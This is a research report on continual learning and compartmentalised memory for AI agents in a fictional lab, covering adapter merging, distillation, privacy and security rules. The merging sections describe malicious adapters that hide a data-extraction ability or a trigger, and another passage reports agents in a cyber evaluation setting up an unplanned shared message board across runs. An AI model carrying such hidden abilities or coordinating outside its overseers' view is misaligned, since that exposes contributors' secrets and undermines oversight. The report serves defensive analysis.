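An adapter can forget what it learned earlier, but training it doesn't change the frozen base model. It can still weaken the model's general abilities while it is on. After Biderman and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of code, the model with a rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5%. After the maths training, the two scored almost the same.

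With a full copy, the lab can recover lost abilities only if it has kept the original base model. A shared learner whose weights keep changing has the same problem, and whatever it forgets is lost for all eight compartments. If it trains on one compartment's logs after another, later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. Mixing old and new examples from every compartment helps, but the lab must then keep a store of every compartment's logs.

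Researchers are trying to make repeated updates safer. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, train a model to choose which of its own layers to update for each new text. The reward is:

r = u − λf

Here u measures how well the model learned the new text, f measures how much it forgot of earlier texts, and λ sets how much forgetting counts. The method kept more old knowledge than ordinary sequential updates did. Behrouz and colleagues instead move lessons into newly activated weights, so new learning doesn't have to overwrite old learning.

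For now, the most dependable method is to retrain from the base model on everything worth keeping, as Dennis and colleagues did. Doing this every night takes much more computation than training only on new material. If each day adds the same amount of material, training only on what is new means processing 180 days' worth over 180 days, while retraining nightly on everything so far means processing 16,290 days' worth, or about 90 times as much. A lab that updates nightly but retrains from the base model once a month would process about 800 days' worth, or four and a half times as much as training only on new material. It would also have to be selective about what it keeps, because turning each fact into 20 dialogues gave Dennis and colleagues about 18,000 training examples for each small software project.

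## What do compartments lose by not learning from one another?

Even if each of the fictional lab's eight learners absorbs its own compartment's work perfectly, the recipe team's agents learn nothing from the architecture team's failures, and Dr. Chen's agents learn nothing from either team. How much this matters depends on what they would have learned.

Some of what a compartment learns is general research skill that should help in any other compartment, such as how to debug a crashed training run, use the lab's tools, or design an experiment that tells two explanations apart. The rest is findings about one project, such as a bug in one dataset, which may be useless elsewhere. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts reusable knowledge into tools and skills, strategy, dependence on earlier data, user context, and domain knowledge. In a lab, tools, skills and strategy would mostly be general, while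 dependence on earlier data would mostly concern one project. Domain knowledge could be either. For example, the better learning schedule came out of one project, but every team that trains models could use it.

### Research skill from earlier projects

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether skill carries over from one machine-learning project to the next. The researchers gave five agents sequences of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. An agent had 30 minutes per task to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout, but one version of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from task to task, while another started afresh every time.

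Agents that kept their history started much faster. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution after 9.5 minutes on average, compared with 18.7 minutes without history. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end the lead was only 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose final solutions clearly improved, by 7.6 points. The two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished slightly worse with history.

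Qin and colleagues also tested whether the history has to be relevant. On a sequence of energy-forecasting tasks, they replaced the full history with "insight cards", an agent's short summaries of a lesson, the evidence for it, and when it might fail. Some agents received cards from earlier tasks in the same sequence, and others from an unrelated sequence. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four models tested, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lowered those models' scores for finding good solutions early. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, final results were about as good with unrelated cards as with relevant ones. These two models may have gained mainly general working habits, though one sequence of five tasks is limited evidence.

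Some lessons did harm. Very specific cards made Sonnet stick to a weaker type of forecasting model, and other agents replaced a sound solution with one that looked better only on the development data.

On this evidence, an agent without outside experience loses mostly time. Qin and colleagues' agents could catch up by running more experiments, which took little compute. But if one experiment occupies a large cluster for a week, a slow start could use up the whole budget. However, the comparison exaggerates what compartments lose, because an agent in a compartment keeps its own team's history, while the control agents kept nothing.

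A model clearly benefits from its own team's history. In *SCLATE* (2026), which simulates 30 working days, all ten models did better with every memory set-up than with no memory, although no single memory system was best for every model. *ContinualSkillBench* likewise found that working through related tasks in sequence generally helps, by amounts that vary widely between models and subjects. Compartments still allow a model to learn from its own team's work, so the loss depends on how much other teams' history would add.

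### Meta's Routed Continual Learning

In October 2026, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta tested what happens when agents pool experience from very different kinds of work. For *Routed Continual Learning*, they shuffled 398 problems of seven kinds into one stream. Of these, 301 came from *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), where each kind of work has a deliberately hidden structure that experience can reveal. These were 120 poker hands against opponents with exploitable habits, 90 radio-monitoring problems, 40 database questions, 20 population studies, 19 software issues and 12 sales forecasts. The other 97 were customer-service conversations at a bank. The agents received no labels identifying the kind of problem.

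Philip and colleagues compared four arrangements:

- **No memory:** the agent forgets everything after each problem.
- **One global history:** the agent reads the record of all earlier problems, up to 100,000 tokens. Beyond that, the system drops the oldest material.
- **Routed histories:** before each problem, a language model called the router reads the problem and a short description of each existing group of past work, or cluster. It assigns the problem to one cluster or starts a new one. The agent reads only that cluster's history, and each cluster has its own 100,000-token limit.
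- **Routed memory systems:** the router also chooses how a new cluster stores what it learns. It can keep the full history, write short strategies, or fit one of three statistical models to numerical results.

For the six kinds of work from the benchmark, the score is:

score = (r − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r is the average reward, r₀ is the published reward of GPT-5.4 with no memory, and r_max is the highest possible reward. A score of 0 therefore matches GPT-5.4 without memory, and 1 is perfect. The banking conversations keep their own scale from 0 to 1, and all seven kinds of work count equally. These are the averages over five runs:

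| Model | No memory | One global history | Routed histories | Routed memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a global history added only 0.038 to the score, and dividing the history into clusters added another 0.219. Opus 5 did slightly worse with the global history than with no memory. The global history was also the most expensive option, because the agent had to read a long record before every problem. A full run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $456 with the global history, compared with $89 with no memory and $126 with routed memory systems.

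The single pool barely helped because most of it was irrelevant to any given problem. An agent about to play a poker hand had to read through bank policies and database queries. Everything also shared the same 100,000 tokens, so a run of banking conversations could push out what the agent had learned about its poker opponents. Keeping the plain history had worked better than dedicated memory systems when the benchmark's designers tested the six kinds of work separately, but it lost that advantage when Philip and colleagues mixed the work together.

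The comparison gives routing some advantage, because each cluster had its own history limit and the routed agents could keep several times as much in total. The scores don't separate the benefit of this extra history from the benefit of removing irrelevant material.

A further test suggests that a single pool of memories can work if the agent can search it. The memory system ReasoningBank writes short strategies after each problem and retrieves those attached to the most similar earlier problem. Splitting its memory into clusters gave no consistent improvement and raised the cost by 8% to 29%. Philip and colleagues suggest this is because ReasoningBank already picks out relevant memories. With or without the split, it scored below routed memory systems.

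### Relevance is different from clearance

The router groups work by what is useful, so these results don't show that security compartments, which group work by who may see it, make agents better at research. If Dr. Chen's agent asks how a data mixture affects the best learning schedule, a good router will send the question to the recipe team's cluster, which has the most relevant experience, but a clearance check would block access to that cluster.

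We also learn little from the experiment about what agents lose when they can't use relevant experience from other compartments. An agent learns almost nothing about bank policy from playing poker, so it loses little when the two are kept apart. A lab's training recipe, architecture and data curation have much more in common. A better test for a lab would be to divide closely related work by how secret it is, then compare the result with a shared memory that agents can search well.

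The routers sometimes split related work by mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol divided the 97 banking problems into 23 to 27 clusters in four of its five runs, and Opus 4.7 divided them into 86 in one run. Philip and colleagues count these as routing errors but don't estimate their effect. When they replaced the router with a fixed assignment based on the true kind of work, the average score rose by 0.014 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.071 for Gemini.

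Philip and colleagues treat security as a separate matter, calling for authorisation by task and user and for isolation across security boundaries. In a compartmented lab, the router could choose only among clusters the user is cleared for, so its choices would be worse whenever the best cluster was off limits to that user.

### Can agents use one another's experience?

Agents working on the same problem can gain a lot by pooling what they learn. Philip and colleagues describe an OpenAI cyber-capability evaluation in which separately started agents created an unplanned shared message board, passed findings between runs, and gained capabilities that individual agents lacked.

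*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether one model can use notes that another model wrote. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Agents using Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through the same 97 banking tasks four times. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for the next attempt. The team then froze each model's memory and gave it to the other model. Mistral's success rate was 22.4 percentage points higher with Sonnet's memory than with no memory, and Sonnet's was 6.6 points higher with Mistral's.

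So a lesson written by one model can be useful to another. But the second model faced the same tasks the first had been corrected on. This is like handing one project to a new agent, which compartments already allow, so it is weak evidence about sharing between projects. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a model did worse with another model's memory than with none, because the notes mixed useful knowledge with the first model's habits.

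### Lessons that spread too far

Experience from other projects can also make an agent worse. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, gave a coding agent nine families of program-repair tasks, including fixing range-boundary and ordering mistakes. After each round, the agent could propose a rule of up to 360 characters. The system kept the rule only if tests showed it helped with the family it came from.

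In one version, the system applied the agent's rule to every later task. The first rule came from boundary tasks in all eight runs, and it raised scores on those tasks by 0.40 but cut scores on two other task families by 0.46 and 0.23. The average score over the whole run was 0.775 when the agent never learned anything, 0.713 when the rule applied to every later task, and 0.816 when it applied only to boundary tasks, so the loss came from applying a good rule to the wrong tasks.

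This global memory was crude, though, because it could hold only one rule at a time. In 27 further runs of the same length, with the families in random order, separate memories beat it by 0.063, but they beat a shared store with room for nine rules and a simple text search by only 0.026. Better storage and search therefore removed more than half of the difference. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, which was already better at the tasks, every version scored between 0.909 and 0.916, including the one that never learned. Interference in a pooled memory therefore seems to come largely from poor search, and it may matter less for models that are already good at the tasks.

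*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and shared memories on a wider range of work, using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The tasks covered software repair, web research, academic questions and the use of apps and other tools. Agents kept a separate memory for each benchmark, carried one memory through the benchmarks in order, or used one memory for a shuffled mixture. Across three models and five memory methods, separate memories were the most reliable. A shared memory generally did better when the tasks were shuffled than when agents worked through the benchmarks in order.

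Whether mixing memories helped depended on the method. With GPT-5.4, the ACE method, which keeps adding lessons to the instructions in the prompt, scored 47.1% with separate memories and 42.4% with mixed memory. The model scored 45.8% with no memory, so mixed memory was worse than none. A-Mem, which stores linked notes and retrieves them as needed, improved from 47.7% with separate memories to 50.4% with mixed memory.

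A-Mem's improvement is weaker evidence for pooling than it looks, because it came entirely from one customer-service benchmark, where the score rose from 50% to 76% but scores varied widely between runs. A-Mem's average on the other five benchmarks fell from 47.2% to 45.3%.

These tests give mixed results partly because their tasks have different amounts in common. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) controlled for this by comparing sequences designed so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones with ordinary sequences that didn't guarantee any reuse. Memory systems differed clearly in how well they learned on the designed sequences. On ordinary sequences, and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes lowered performance.

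In the fictional lab, some pairs of compartments would therefore gain more from sharing than others. The recipe and architecture teams probably use the same training software and run into many of the same bugs. An agent that works on speeding up inference would learn less from failed attempts to filter web pages.

Interference is harder to avoid when the shared learning goes into weights, because an agent can ignore an irrelevant note, but a change to the weights can affect everything the model does. In *Agent-Dice*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to operate phone apps. Training on one dataset, AndroidControl, raised the share of individual steps the model got right on that dataset from 52% to 62%, but lowered its share on another dataset of phone tasks, AITZ, from 41% to 21%. After training on three datasets in turn, the model was worse than the original on two of them.

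Wu and colleagues attribute this to updates that push the same weight in opposite directions. Training on the datasets one after another makes the problem worse through catastrophic forgetting.

### Separate training compared with joint training

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on what compartments lose by training separately. It describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, designed for organisations that want to build a language model together without sharing their data. The system starts with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward layers, which hold most of its weights, and trains the copy, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens of private text. The original layers stay frozen beside the copy, so every expert learns to work with the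 same original layers.

The finished system combines the experts. For each token, represented by numbers x, a router picks a few of them and calculates a weighted sum:

output = Σ pᵢ(x) Mᵢ(x)

Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. Each owner trains the part of the router that selects its own expert, using only its own data and the public model. The owners can then tune the router briefly on public text that resembles their private data.

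Shi and colleagues compared this with training one mixture-of-experts model on everyone's data. They used public text and three simulated private datasets, on maths, code and educational material. The average covers eight groups of tests, including the three shown here:

| Model | Maths | Code | Varied reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 35.6 | 36.9 |
| Maths expert alone | 50.4 | 18.1 | 45.4 | 42.5 |
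| Code expert alone | 6.0 | 22.4 | 38.2 | 27.5 |
| Separately trained experts, combined | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 49.4 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 54.4 | 51.5 |

With the same amount of computing, the combined experts did slightly better than joint training. They achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that joint training gave with all the data and twice the computing. This should encourage organisations that can't pool their data.

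However, agents in a strict compartment could use only their own expert, not the combined model, so the experts' separate scores matter more. On its own subject, each expert kept up with joint training given the same amount of computing, scoring 50.4 against 49.4 in maths and 22.4 against 22.2 in code. Joint training on all the data scored 3.0 points higher in maths and 4.6 higher in code. The gap was much larger on varied reasoning, where the maths expert scored 45.4 and the fully joint model scored 54.4.

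If research compartments behaved the same way, specialists would lose little on routine work in their own field and more on problems that need several fields. The RAND team's worry about AI researchers who need to combine ideas would then apply to AI agents too. The comparison is limited because a lab's compartments would be much narrower than maths or code. The fully joint model also used more compute and had more weights than a single expert, so sharing explains only part of the gap.

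Combining experts also brings back some of the leakage that separate training prevents. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 maths documents from each model by prompting it with the beginning of each document. They recovered 1.6% from the maths expert alone and 0.7% from a combined model that included it, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on the documents. Owners can still withdraw their data by removing the expert trained on it. In a test with eight datasets, removing the news expert made the combined model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

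### A rough model of the loss

A simple model shows how the loss could grow with the number of compartments. It is only an illustration. Suppose an agent's error rate falls as a power of its experience N, where c and b are positive constants:

E(N) = cN⁻ᵇ

A larger b means that the agent learns faster from experience. If the lab divides the experience evenly among eight compartments, each learner gets N/8, and its error rate is:

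E(N/8) = c(N/8)⁻ᵇ = 8ᵇ × E(N)

Splitting therefore multiplies the error rate by 1.23 if b is 0.1, and by 1.87 if b is 0.3. An error rate of 10% with pooled learning would become 12.3% or 18.7%. Each compartment would need eight times as much experience of its own to get back to 10%.

Small compartments lose the most. A compartment that produces half of the lab's experience has an error rate 1.07 times the pooled rate if b is 0.1, and 1.23 times if b is 0.3. For a compartment that produces 2%, the figures are 1.48 and 3.23. A new research team with few past experiments would therefore gain much more from sharing than the large recipe team.

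The model assumes that another team's experience is as useful as an agent's own, which the experiments above contradict. Suppose instead that each unit of outside experience is worth a fraction r of a unit from the agent's own compartment. With eight equal compartments, isolation then multiplies the error rate by:

(1 + 7r)ᵇ

If r is 1, this gives the original figures. If r is 0.1, the multiplier is only 1.05 for b = 0.1 and 1.17 for b = 0.3. If r is negative, as it was for Cheng and colleagues' global rule, the agent does better alone. Better search should raise r by keeping irrelevant lessons away from the agent.

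The model also leaves out what the compartments already share. Their agents start from the same base model and can read the same published papers, so they may never need to learn many general skills from one another. Some errors don't depend on experience, so isolation can't make them worse.

However, a smooth curve describes discoveries poorly. The recipe team's agent needed 41 runs to find the better learning schedule. If three other compartments train models and their agents search in the same way, they could spend another 123 runs finding it again. If they never look for it, they will keep paying for computing that the better schedule would save.

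## What can go wrong when separately trained adapters or copies are merged?

Merging might avoid those repeated searches with little extra work. Each compartment trains its own adapter, and the lab adds the eight results together without anyone handing over a log. But the merged model can be worse than the adapters that went into it, leak one team's secrets to the other seven, or pass on one team's mistakes.

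### Adding up the changes

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, give the usual formula:

merged = base + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − base)

Here θᵢ stands for the weights after training in compartment i, and λᵢ sets how much that compartment counts. The difference θᵢ − base, called a task vector, is the total change from training. For an adapter, it is BA. If the lab sets all eight λs to 1/8, it gets a plain average. In task arithmetic, the lab tunes the λs instead.

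Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50. Training on the recipe team's logs raises it by 0.40, and training on the architecture team's logs lowers it by 0.40. The average of the two models is:

0.50 + ½(0.40) + ½(−0.40) = 0.50

The merged model has the base model's old value at that weight, so both teams have lost what they learned there. Only the recipe team changed a second weight, by 0.20. Averaging two models cuts this change to 0.10, and averaging eight cuts it to 0.025. Setting every λ to 1 would restore the full 0.20, but if all eight teams had learned the same 0.20 change, the sum would be 1.60, far more than any of them needed.

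*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common refinements. TIES drops small changes, then picks a sign for each weight, plus or minus, based on which has the larger total. It averages only the changes with that sign. If the architecture team had lowered the first weight by 0.30 instead of 0.40, TIES would keep the recipe team's 0.40 increase in full and discard the 0.30 decrease. The changes would not cancel, but the merged model would still lose what the architecture team's model had learned at that weight. DARE drops a random share of each model's changes and scales up the rest to compensate, so the two models' changes conflict at fewer weights.

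The sum of the corrections from eight rank-32 adapters can have a rank as high as 256, so a lab that wants a single rank-32 adapter has to compress the sum and lose some of it.

### Do updates at right angles merge well?

If updates interfere because they overlap, a lab could try to keep them at right angles, so that no adapter's changes lie along another's. In June 2026, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues tested the idea behind this approach in *PermDoRA*. They used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the direction and size of a change separately. They trained adapters on different topics from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and merged two or three at a time.

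One merging method took an ordinary average, and the other averaged directions and sizes separately. The second should have worked better if overlapping directions were the problem, but both scored 0.53% with pairs of adapters for Llama 3.1. The angles between updates also predicted poorly which merges worked. The team suspects that adapters interfere later in the computation, where each one processes numbers that the other has altered.

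That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The merged models' average accuracies ranged from about 0.5% to 1.2%, which is too low to distinguish a good merge from a bad one. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also report a headline gain of 0.1178 in SimpleQA accuracy from a topic's own adapter, but that figure comes from a separate test of three topics, and their main table gives 0.0114. If the larger figure is right, merging destroyed nearly everything the adapters had learned, whereas the smaller one would mean they had learned little to begin with.

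The team also explains the tie by calling the updates "nearly collinear", meaning that they point in almost the same direction. Yet the average cosine they measured with Llama was about 0.15, or roughly 81 degrees, so the updates were already close to right angles and still merged badly. This result and AdapterSwap's poor results from averaging are good reasons to test every merged model instead of relying on a measurement of its parts.

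### Merging and distilling specialists at scale

Companies do merge large models successfully. *Command A* (2025) describes how separate teams at the AI company Cohere started from one common model and trained experts in areas such as code, safety and languages. Cohere averaged the experts' weights once after supervised training and again after preference training, choosing the λs by hand. The merged model performed nearly as well as the experts, and more complicated merging methods did not improve it significantly.

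Cohere's teams didn't work in isolation, though. They also trained each expert on a small amount of data from other domains to keep it compatible with the rest. Even small differences in style or formatting could make one expert damage another. The fictional lab could use only unclassified material as this shared data, and its compartments would have to agree on formats. Cohere also gave the merged model a final round of training, partly to repair damage from merging.

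Other developers have used distillation instead of merging weights. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained specialists in six domains and used them to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines more than ten specialists by on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek says avoids the performance losses common in weight merging.

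In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answer to, say, a maths problem. The maths specialist then reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for every token. Training reduces the difference between the two:

loss = average over tokens of Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The student gives token v the probability p(v), and the specialist gives it q(v). The loss is zero when the two probabilities match, so the student learns mainly where it differs from the specialist.

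Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared this with merging for three specialists in maths, following instructions and software engineering. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, did the same in November with six specialists that had moved much further from their common starting point. The table gives the share of the specialists' improvement that each combined model kept:

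| Method | Ma and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 33% | 24% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 37% |
| TIES | – | 42% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 94% | 30% |
| Improved distillation | – | 97% |

The two columns come from different models and use slightly different scores, but the contrast is large. Task arithmetic and basic distillation worked well on Ma and colleagues' specialists, which were trained only with reinforcement learning. Both methods did badly on Liang and colleagues' specialists, which also had large-scale supervised training. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports a similar split. Distillation recovered a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning but struggled with tool-use and medical specialists trained on examples.

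In continual learning, models from eight compartments will probably diverge more after a year of separate training than after a week, so a lab that plans to merge them should do so often.

Liang and colleagues reached 97% by starting the student from a plain average of all the models, then training it on questions that only a specialist had answered correctly. They weighted every specialist equally and used a frozen copy of the starting model to protect existing skills. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar frozen copy. The specialists averaged 73.7 and the original student 70.1, so the possible improvement was small. Plain averaging left two of the six abilities slightly worse than before any specialist had trained.

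Merging and distillation also work well together. Chang and colleagues merged five specialist models for tasks that combine images and text, which raised the score from the base model's 58.1 to 67.6. A short distillation then raised it to 69.8, close to the 70.9 for the best specialist in each domain. Supervised training on pooled data reached only 65.9. In Ma and colleagues' test, joint reinforcement learning on all three domains kept 88% of the improvement, while distillation kept 94%. Separate training followed by consolidation can beat pooling the data from the start, at least for broad skills like these, though research know-how may not combine as well.

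Distillation loses some of merging's security advantage because it requires questions from each compartment's work and a running copy of each specialist, whereas merging requires only the finished weights. DeepSeek stores all its specialists' weights centrally, which in the fictional lab would put eight compartments' learning in one place. Ma and colleagues run each specialist as a separate service, which would suit compartments better, but the student's answers and the specialist's probabilities would still cross the compartment boundary.

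### Share's common set of directions

*Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Share, which falls between merging adapters and keeping them separate. Share stacks the adapters' matrices and keeps only the few directions that account for most of what they contain. Each task then needs only a short list of coefficients that sets how much of each direction to use. For each new task, Share trains a few temporary directions and recalculates the common set to cover old and new tasks.

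The experimenters tried this on six language tasks with a model of 125 million parameters. Separate adapters averaged 83.4 and Share averaged 78.7. About two-thirds of the gap came from one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A separate adapter scored 86.8% on it, while Share scored 68.4%, the same as always giving the more common answer. Share matched the separate adapters only when it could reuse some data from earlier tasks.

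Share cuts storage from 81.6 MB to 0.29 MB in this test, which would matter to someone with hundreds of adapters. The fictional lab has eight, so it would gain little. The common directions would also come from all eight compartments' work, so only someone cleared for all eight could safely hold them.

### Does merging hide a secret?

Averaging shrinks each contributor's changes, so a lab might hope it also hides their secrets. In the most direct test of this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned four models of two to four billion parameters on texts such as the Enron emails, which contained personal details, then merged each with another model and tried to extract the details.

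An ordinary attack, which supplies the text just before a detail, worked less well after merging. Its success rate on the emails fell from 17.4% to 10.9% for Llama and from 20.3% to 10.3% for Gemma. But the success rate of another, which asks the model for a missing detail, rose from 3.5% to 6.8% for Llama. Both attacks were tested on merges with a malicious model. Neither used that model's hidden abilities, but merging with an honest model might still give somewhat different numbers.

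Other evidence also suggests that merging dilutes private data without removing it. Combining FlexOlmo's experts reduced extraction of the maths documents but didn't stop it. In Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' merges, an auditor could still distinguish the topics an adapter was trained on from other topics, with a score of about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Identifying topics is much easier than extracting a secret, but this result means the merged weights still carry traces of each contributor's data.

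Dilution is a poor defence for a compartmented lab because merging also lets more people query the model. Only people cleared for the recipe could query the recipe adapter, but all eight teams can query the merged model. A 10.9% chance of extracting a secret from a model that everyone uses is worse than a 17.4% chance from a model whose users already know it. Stronger dilution would help, but it would also weaken the learning that the lab wanted to share.

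A malicious contributor can make a merged model leak much more private data. Guo and colleagues trained the partner model to help retrieve other people's private data while looking like an ordinary specialist. After the merge, an attacker using this hidden ability recovered 27.4% of the details from Llama and 32.0% from Gemma, more than the ordinary attack had recovered before merging. Inside a lab, someone who could alter the adapter from the least protected compartment might use it to extract the recipe team's secrets.

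### One bad contributor

A bad adapter can cause harms other than theft. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on fine-tuned models and lists shared adapters as one of four main entry points. One goal of these attacks is bad behaviour that persists through merging, further training and attempts at repair. In the paper's own tests, some older attacks no longer worked on newer models, but defences designed for one stage of training rarely stopped attacks from another. A lab that checks its training data carefully would therefore still need to check the finished adapters.

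Contributors can cause harm without meaning to. Li and colleagues found that harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training. In the fictional lab, an adapter trained to complete experiments quickly might make the merged model less likely to stop when something looks wrong. *Command A* describes milder "collisions", where one expert lowers the others' performance.

Cohere looks for collisions with leave-one-out merges. It leaves one expert out, merges the rest, and checks whether the scores improve. Eight compartments would need eight such merges, which take almost no compute. Testing the merged models takes much more, since Cohere used 500 separate metrics to guide its final model. The lab would also need tests from every compartment, and those tests may be secret.

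A leave-one-out merge would probably catch an adapter that makes the model worse at debugging, but it would miss one with a hidden trigger. Merging still lets the lab examine each contribution separately before it reaches anyone else, which nightly training on pooled logs doesn't. Distillation makes that examination less reliable because it can pass on hidden traits through text that looks harmless.

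### Differential privacy and merging

The lab could instead limit what each adapter reveals before merging by training it with differential privacy, which relies on clipping and noise. The method promises that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results:

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A is the training procedure, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. When ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any particular example, so nobody can learn much about that example from the model. Apart from δ, including an example can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most about 55 times as likely when ε = 4. Merging can't weaken this guarantee, because it uses only weights that are already private.

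The privacy guarantee covers only one example, but the recipe team's learning schedule may appear in hundreds of logs. For a secret that appears in k examples, ε becomes k times as large. At 100 examples and ε = 4, the limit would be e⁴⁰⁰, which is no protection. The lab would have to treat all the logs that contain the schedule as one example, and training would then need much more noise.

Private models can also be harder to merge. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, an August study, explain this with an approximation for how much a model's error rises when merging moves its weights:

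increase in error ≈ ½ × sharpness × distance²

Sharpness measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from where training left them. Distance is how far merging moves them, and doubling it quadruples the added error. Clipping and noise increased both in the team's experiments. Small changes to the trained weights raised the error more, and the weights ended further from the common base model, which tends to leave the separate models further from their average.

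Small image models trained on eight tasks with differential privacy (ε = 4) averaged 79.7% accuracy when used separately. Accuracy fell to 46.0% when their weights were simply averaged and to 57.5% when they were merged with TIES. Training that favoured flatter regions of the loss landscape and penalised distance from the base model raised the TIES result to 62.1%. With a small language model, the score fell less, from 80.6 when used separately to 72.6 after averaging.

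Privacy can't account for all of these drops, because merging ordinary models loses accuracy too, and the main tables include no merge of non-private models for comparison. The link to sharpness and distance is better supported than the size of the effect. A lab that wanted both privacy and merging should still expect both weaker adapters and a worse merge.

### What the lab must keep to undo a merge

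Suppose the lab discovers in June that the inference team's adapter from March contained a planted flaw. If it merged by simple addition and has done nothing to the model since, it can subtract the adapter's share:

repaired = merged − λᵢ(θᵢ − base)

To subtract one adapter from a merge of eight, a lab needs the original base model, the exact adapter that was merged, and its scaling coefficient λ. If the lab used a plain average, it would also want to rescale the remaining seven. Merging those seven again from scratch is just as easy and avoids rounding errors.

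Subtracting a discarded adapter from the merged model doesn't work after TIES, because that adapter also influenced which signs the method chose and so which of the other teams' changes it kept. The lab has to repeat the merge without the discarded adapter, which requires having kept all the others. With DARE, the lab also needs a record of which changes the method dropped at random.

Storage is a minor problem with adapters. Each set of eight takes 80 GB, so keeping the sets from a year of monthly merges takes 960 GB, slightly less than one copy of the base model. Keeping eight full copies every month would take 96 TB over the same year.

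Further training makes a merge much harder to undo. Distillation and repair training change the weights in ways that subtraction can't reverse, so the lab would have to return to a clean earlier version of the model and repeat the training without the bad contributor. It would also need the questions, specialists and settings for that training. In Cohere's process, the second group of experts started from the first merged model, so removing an expert from the first merge would mean retraining every expert in the second. If the fictional lab builds each month's adapters on the previous month's merged model, a flaw from March will have affected every compartment's work by June.

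The archive is also an attractive target. If the lab merged the adapters by simple addition, anyone who has the merged weights, the base model, the λs and seven of the adapters can recover the eighth by subtraction. The lab should store each adapter under its own compartment's keys and let only the merging process read all eight. People who receive the merged weights shouldn't also have access to the archive.

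Repairing the merged model, even perfectly, can't make people forget what they have already read. If Dr. Chen's assistant used the merged model for three months, the recipe team's learning schedule may already be in her scripts and her own compartment's logs. So the lab also needs a record of who used the merged model and which later adapters were trained on its output.

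## Can a lab share general skill and keep its secrets apart?

Because a bad merge is so hard to undo, the lab would do better to decide beforehand what may enter the shared model. It could give all eight compartments a common model and let each one train its own adapter. Whatever a compartment learned would stay in that compartment until someone released it.

### No reading up, no writing down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) set out two military security rules after the US Air Force grew worried about the security of shared mainframes. A program may not read anything more secret than its clearance allows (no reading up), and it may not write to anywhere less secret than what it is reading (no writing down). The lab could apply the second rule to its agents' notes.

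The ban on writing data to a lower security level guards against malicious software as well as careless people. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, describes the attack that Bell and LaPadula feared, in which someone without clearance leaves a program where a cleared administrator might run it, and the program copies secret files to a place its author can read. The rule blocks the copying whatever the program's purpose, which makes it suitable for AI agents, whose motives nobody can fully check. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, adopts the same rules and has the host system enforce them so that users can't switch them off.

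In a later volume of the same work, Bell (1974) gives every program and file a level L and a set of categories C, which work like a lab's compartments. A program S may:

- read file O if L(O) ≤ L(S) and C(O) ⊆ C(S)
- add to file O without reading it if L(O) ≥ L(S) and C(O) ⊇ C(S)
- both read and change file O if the levels and the categories are equal

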